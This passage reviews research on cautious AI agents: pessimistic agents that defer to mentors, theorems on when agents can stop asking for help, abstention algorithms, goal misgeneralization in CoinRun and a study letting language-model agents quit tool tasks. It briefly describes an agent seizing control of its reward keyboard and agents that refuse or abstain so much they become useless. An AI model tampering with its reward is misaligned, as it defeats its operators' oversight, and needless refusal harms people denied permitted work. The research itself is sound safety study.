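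Mentee measures how much it expects to learn by how much it expects its beliefs to change over the next m steps if the mentor chooses every action. It does this for many values of m, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would in effect learn an infinite amount, which is impossible because its initial uncertainty is finite. The probability of deferring therefore approaches zero, and Mentee eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately enough to do at least as well as the mentor.

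The decline can be slow. For a two-armed bandit, Cohen and colleagues calculate that after n trials of an arm, the expected information from one more is roughly proportional to 1/n. The thousandth trial should therefore provide about a tenth as much information as the hundredth.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also beat three agents that explored by themselves until they fell into traps.

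Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. It leaves exploration to the mentor, but when it acts by itself, it may take a new action that looks good on average but turns out to be disastrous. In the route-planning table above, the new road has the highest average value, about 0.80 compared with 0.66 for the back streets. Mentee would therefore take it when not deferring, but the pessimistic agent at β = 0.95 would not. Pessimism adds Theorem 11, but in exchange the agent gives up harmless novelties.

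Cohen and colleagues also explain why they settle for matching a mentor. The stronger guarantee in this literature is *asymptotic optimality*, which means that in any computable environment, the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. They prove that if near-perfect rewards cannot be sustained forever, an agent with the strong form of this guarantee will eventually either cause each possible event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it.

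Their argument mirrors the proof of Theorem 11. For any action the agent has stopped trying, there is a computable environment that fits all the data so far and in which one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it keeps trying every action. The pessimistic agent doesn't try the action at all, because one attempt might instead end all rewards. Cohen and colleagues know of no formal guarantee between matching a benchmark and asymptotic optimality, and they present finding one as an open problem.

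### Cohen's doubts about a safe agent's usefulness

In his 2020 post, Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. He thinks more pessimism would almost certainly make it less likely to exceed human performance, although he hasn't tried to prove this. He says the agent might never become "particularly superhuman" at a safe β.

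In the comment on the post, Shah reads this as a warning that the agent may end up always deferring. Taken literally, that would contradict Corollary 7, which holds for any fixed β below 1. The difference may not matter much in practice, because even under the corollary the agent could defer for longer than anyone is prepared to wait. More broadly, Shah argues that a method has to be useful enough to replace other AI techniques and safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and he is not convinced that one setting of β can achieve both.

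Cohen has some reason to hope that the most worrying cases require less pessimism than the theorem does. He imagines an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. Either the reward depends on how satisfied its human operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that acts only on the keyboard hypothesis would take control of the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its selected set would expect a low reward for doing so, because the operators would be unhappy.

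If the two hypotheses have weights of 0.70 and 0.29, for instance, β = 0.95 is enough to include both. Cohen thinks this kind of restraint needs a much lower β than Theorem 11 requires for a strong guarantee against killing everyone. Cohen and Hutter repeat the argument in an appendix but don't rely on it much. They recommend taking informal arguments for danger more seriously than informal arguments for safety.

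Cohen returns to the drawbacks in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which outlines a more practical version of the agent. An adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting past data almost as well as the best model available. The agent then trains in this world-model. The amount of misfit allowed has the same role as β. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act.

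The essay proposes three ways to reduce this cost:

- **More data.** Recorded examples of actions that turned out well prevent the adversary from inventing disasters for them. The mentor does the same job in the 2020 agent.
- **Selective pessimism.** A designer with a collection of truths and lies could make the agent pessimistic only about whether it is lying. It would treat other risks neutrally, such as the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.
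- **Handicaps for bad models.** If dangerous world-models have to be more complicated than harmless ones, a lower level of pessimism is enough to guard against the danger.

Selective pessimism is the most direct answer to the bridge problem, because the agent could cross without first ruling out every imaginable disaster. But it gives up the main attraction of Theorem 11, protection against disasters the designers haven't thought of, because the designers would have to know which questions call for caution.

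Cohen's last reply is that an overly pessimistic agent would fail gracefully instead of catastrophically. This is fair for an agent that defers to a competent mentor. The mentor has to do the work, and nobody gets the better policy, but the outcome is no worse than having no agent. The reply is weaker if the owners respond to a useless agent by lowering β until it acts, or by replacing it with a less cautious system. That concern is behind Shah's objection.

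### A version that runs, tested on a small grid

Cohen and Hutter's agent can be run exactly only with a very simple set of world-models, and Cohen warned in 2020 that practical approximations might lose the safety results. Part of the difficulty is measuring uncertainty well enough without too much computation. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), addresses this with a new kind of Gaussian process. Doubling the amount of data multiplies the computing time by about eight with the standard method, but by only slightly more than two with Cohen's. The thesis also develops a pessimistic imitator. For this imitator, a limit on the probability of an event when the demonstrator acts implies a limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

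In 2021, a team advised by Cohen tested a simpler form of pessimism at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together new collaborators for short research projects. Their agent has no world-models. For each action in each state, it keeps a range of estimates of the total future reward and judges the action by a low point in that range instead of the average.

Suppose the agent thinks that one step has an 80% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while another is sure to be worth 0.5. The risky step has the higher average, 0.72. But an agent that judges each action by the 10th percentile of its possible values counts the risky step as worth nothing and takes the safe one. If it used the 30th percentile, it would count the risky step as worth 0.9 and take it. The designer's choice of percentile has much the same effect as the choice of β.

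The team tested the agent on a grid with random rewards and movements and a cliff around the edge. Going over the cliff meant a reward of zero forever. The mentor moved at random but never stepped over the edge. The agent asked for help less and less until it stopped asking. It earned more than the mentor and never fell off the cliff.

The result shows that a pessimistic agent can learn to act without its mentor outside the idealised theory, at least on a small grid. But the conditions were favourable. A mentor who moves at random among the safe actions will eventually demonstrate all of them, so the agent never had to judge a harmless action that nobody had tried. Such a mentor is also easy to outperform. A harder test would use a skilled mentor who always takes the same route, on a grid with a better route that the mentor never uses. The reasoning behind Theorem 11 implies that a sufficiently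 pessimistic agent would learn to follow the mentor's route by itself and would never try the better one.

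## Asking for help or abstaining when mistakes are irreversible

When a learner is still deferring after a million steps, its designer needs to know whether this is a flaw, because a better algorithm would have stopped by then, or is necessary for safety, because every algorithm that stops asking runs an unacceptable risk. An impossibility theorem can settle the question because it covers every algorithm, whereas Cohen and Hutter's proofs concern one particular agent.

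### A mentor who must always be on call

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* models a run of T steps. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run, so small risks build up.

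The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor for help. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. A good algorithm would bring regret to zero as the number of steps T grows, while asking for help on a shrinking share of those steps.

The paper proves that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee low regret if its number of queries grows more slowly than T. The worst-case regret then approaches 1, which means that the mentor would certainly survive and the agent almost certainly would not. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

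The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into S equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so risk never changes abruptly, even where neighbouring sections have different safe actions. If L is the fastest rate at which risk can change, the wrong action's risk is at most L/(2S).

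With few sections, the agent could ask once in each and be safe from then on. With too many, wrong actions would be almost harmless. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. Suppose L = 1, the agent asks √T times, and there are 10√T sections. Its queries reach at most a tenth of the sections, and in the others it has to guess:

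| Steps | Queries | Sections | Largest risk of one wrong action | Best chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05% | about 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0005% | practically zero |

Even a well-designed agent would keep asking in this environment, because it could not work out from past answers what to do in a section where it has never asked.

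### When questions can become rare

The construction depends on a mentor whose answers in different sections are unrelated, but most mentors follow some pattern. The paper shows that queries can become rare if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too complex.

One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "operate if the reading is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates at a reading of 5 but not at 7. In the construction, every combination of answers across the sections is possible, so the VC dimension is at least the number of sections and grows without limit.

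With a finite VC dimension, the proof also requires that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Otherwise an adversary could keep choosing readings close to the cutoff, where the agent is still unsure. A finite *Littlestone dimension* allows any sequence of inputs, but it is a stricter condition that excludes cutoff rules on a continuous scale. The paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough by itself.

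The other condition is *local generalization*. If the mentor chose an action for one input, using it for another input at distance d must be at most L × d worse than what the mentor would do there. Without a limit of this kind, any wrong action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. That is impossible if it rarely queries the mentor, even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are well spread.

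### The familiarity test

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turn these conditions into a general recipe. They start with an ordinary learning algorithm that makes few mistakes but ignores how serious they are, and add a test of familiarity. At each step:

1. The ordinary algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored example in which the mentor chose that action.
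3. If the distance to this example is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

It also asks at random on a small share of steps, to give the ordinary algorithm something to learn from.

Suppose the agent reads X-rays and proposes to leave a 3.1 mm spot alone, and ε is 0.2 mm. If it has a stored case in which the doctor left a 3.0 mm spot alone, it goes ahead. If the nearest such case is a 2.0 mm spot, it asks for help. The comparison uses only cases where the doctor chose the same action, so spots that the doctor removed don't count, however many there are or however similar they look.

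When the agent acts on its own and is wrong, local generalization limits the loss to L × ε. The total risk is therefore at most L × ε times the number of mistakes. A smaller ε reduces the maximum loss from each mistake but requires more stored examples to cover the range of possible situations. If n numbers describe a situation, the required number of examples grows as 1/εⁿ.

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. With one feature, ε is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's excess risk over the whole run then shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one feature, queries grow as T^(3/4), which is slower than the T^(5/6) of the algorithm in the earlier paper, but the risk also shrinks a little more slowly.

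The number of features matters enormously. The table ignores constants and logarithms:

| Features | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 million | Run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10²⁴ steps would take about 30 million billion years. With five or more features, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that questions become infrequent within a human lifetime. Unlike in the section-by-section construction, a better-informed agent might avoid much of this delay. Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent learns only from its queries, and that starting with a set of recorded examples would remove the need to cover the whole space by asking.

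### From survival to reward

The same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when actions have lasting effects and the environment never resets. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of this setting with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0, and the agent can't tell which is which. Without help it can only guess, but it can learn the right action by asking a good mentor once.

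They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven has regret of almost T. Under some other definitions, that agent would count as a success, because nothing it does in Hell could improve its reward.

Their proof relies on the agent never using payoffs to decide what to do. The guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every definition of risk that satisfies local generalization, including definitions that count drifting away from the states the mentor would reach. An agent that is safe under all of them must reach roughly the same states as the mentor and take roughly the same actions. The reward it loses over the run is at most T + 1 times its total excess risk, and this loss grows more slowly than T.

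The agent becomes self-sufficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever do better than the mentor. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### An advisor the agent can surpass

An earlier guarantee does promise improvement. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can delegate any action to an advisor in an environment that may contain traps. Her advisor has to meet two conditions. It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a best long-term action with a probability above some minimum ε. (This ε is unrelated to the familiarity threshold.)

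Such an advisor can still be very poor. Suppose there are ten harmless actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0, and the advisor picks at random. An agent that always delegates averages 0.1 per step when it could get 1. This is plainly a flaw, since the advisor regularly demonstrates the best action and the agent could switch to it without risk.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It regularly samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

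Delegating then helps settle the disagreement. If the advisor takes the disputed action, this refutes every hypothesis that ruled it out. An advisor who takes the action 1% of the time will first do so after about 100 delegations on average. If the advisor never takes it, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so a far-fetched one can't make it delegate forever. This creates a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and Kosoy's regret bound includes a term for that risk.

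The trade-off depends on the agent's effective horizon. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on the number of delegations only tenfold and reduces the bound on the average loss, compared with the best possible policy, to a tenth. But both bounds grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finitely many states. If the advisor never takes the best action, the second condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

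### When there is nobody to ask

A company that deploys thousands of agents may not have a mentor for each. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only *commit*, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstain*, which always gives zero reward. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. As in the two-armed example, abstaining gives the agent no evidence about committing.

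The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a point that represents the training conditions. The average reward for committing is positive at that point and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Liaw and Plaut first show that the agent must consider distance when deciding whether to commit. Suppose that committing gives a reward of 1 − L × distance, and that very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. The same happens if it commits with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds before committing. This rules out the usual remedy for a stuck bandit learner, trying the unknown arm in a random 1% of rounds.

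The other result shows that caution can make learning impossible. Suppose the run lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Committing might give a reward of 1 every time or 1 − L × T every time. An agent that commits even once risks losing about L × T, and one that never commits risks missing a total reward of T. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

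### Cautious far away, bold close by

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn. It sets a *trusted radius* of ln T and abstains on every input beyond it. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). In each cube, it commits until the upper confidence bound on the payoff, with an allowance for variation within the cube, falls below zero, and abstains from then on.

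So the learner is pessimistic about distant inputs and optimistic about nearby ones. Unless the confidence bound fails, a few unlucky results can't make it give up on a good cube permanently, as they can with the two-armed pessimist. With one feature and 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13.1 and there are about 2,100 cubes. The average loss from committing on any input inside the radius is then at most about 13.1 × L.

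The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the radius. The second covers good opportunities that the agent may miss outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the probability in the second term goes to zero as T grows, so the average regret per round does too.

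This can happen slowly. Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. About 4.8% of these inputs lie beyond the radius in a run of 500,000 rounds, and 2.3% still do in a run of a trillion. Almost none do with the other distribution they tested, a bell curve with a variance of 5.

They tested each distribution with two payoffs for committing, a constant 1 and 1 − distance. Averaged over ten runs, their algorithm did well in all four cases. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three, but had enormous losses when inputs were often extreme and the payoff was 1 − distance. The regret from always abstaining grew in proportion to time in every case.

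### Abstaining for ever, with and without good reason

Suppose a run lasts 100 rounds, L is 1, and every input lies at distance 100. Committing gives a reward of either −99 every time or 1 every time, and one trial is enough to tell which.

| Strategy | Regret if committing pays −99 | Regret if committing pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 100 |
| Commit once, then do whatever pays more | 99 | 0 |
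| Toss a fair coin between these two | 49.5 | 50 |

The trusted radius is ln 100, or about 4.6, so Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains in all 100 rounds. This is hard to fault, because a trial risks almost as much as it could gain, and even with the best possible odds in place of the fair coin, the worst-case expected regret is about 49.7.

Now suppose the inputs stay at distance 100 but the run lasts a million rounds. A single trial still risks only 99, while abstaining throughout could forgo a million. Yet the trusted radius has grown only to 13.8, so the algorithm still abstains in every round. It would not try such an input unless the run lasted at least e¹⁰⁰ rounds, or about 10⁴³. The choice of radius causes this abstention, so a designer who could accept a loss of 99 should set a larger one.

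That judgement depends on whether later rewards can make up for the loss. If −99 stands for a patient's death, a million small gains may not make up for it, in which case the smaller radius is right. The model can't represent this, because it adds losses and gains together. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given run length, since a long enough run makes any fixed loss small by comparison.

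They also suggest that the agent could extend its trusted region wherever nearby results are good, much as SafeOpt does. That wouldn't help in this example, because no input ever falls close enough to the region for the agent to try it.

### Agents that ask too late

In experiments, it has often been difficult to get agents to ask for help soon enough. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

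A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, acted as mentor. The first agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take, and Trinh and colleagues tested each of five measures of this uncertainty on 1,000 levels. The agent did better with each measure than it did without help. But it usually asked only once it had reached the wall, and rarely when it came to the misplaced coin.

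An anomaly detector that looked for unusual observations did better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the mentor earlier in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

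To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The agent's features seem not to have represented the coin at all, since its position had never mattered in training.

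This is a serious problem for any familiarity test. If the agent computes distances from features that leave out the coin, a level with the coin in the wrong place looks familiar, and the agent carries on without asking. Features that respond strongly to irrelevant details, such as the background pattern, would make it ask far too often.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability, and under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent still playing after a long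 time has probably missed the coin, and running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The rule would be much less useful if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

Abstaining has had more encouraging results in language models. Plaut describes a 2025 study in which Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Another model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. More detailed instructions, which required them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences for any possible next action, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

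A model that followed the detailed instructions literally would quit almost every task, because hardly any action is certain to be harmless. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models applied a looser standard. The study did not include a prompt that only told the models to be careful, so the gain in safety may not have come from the option to quit.
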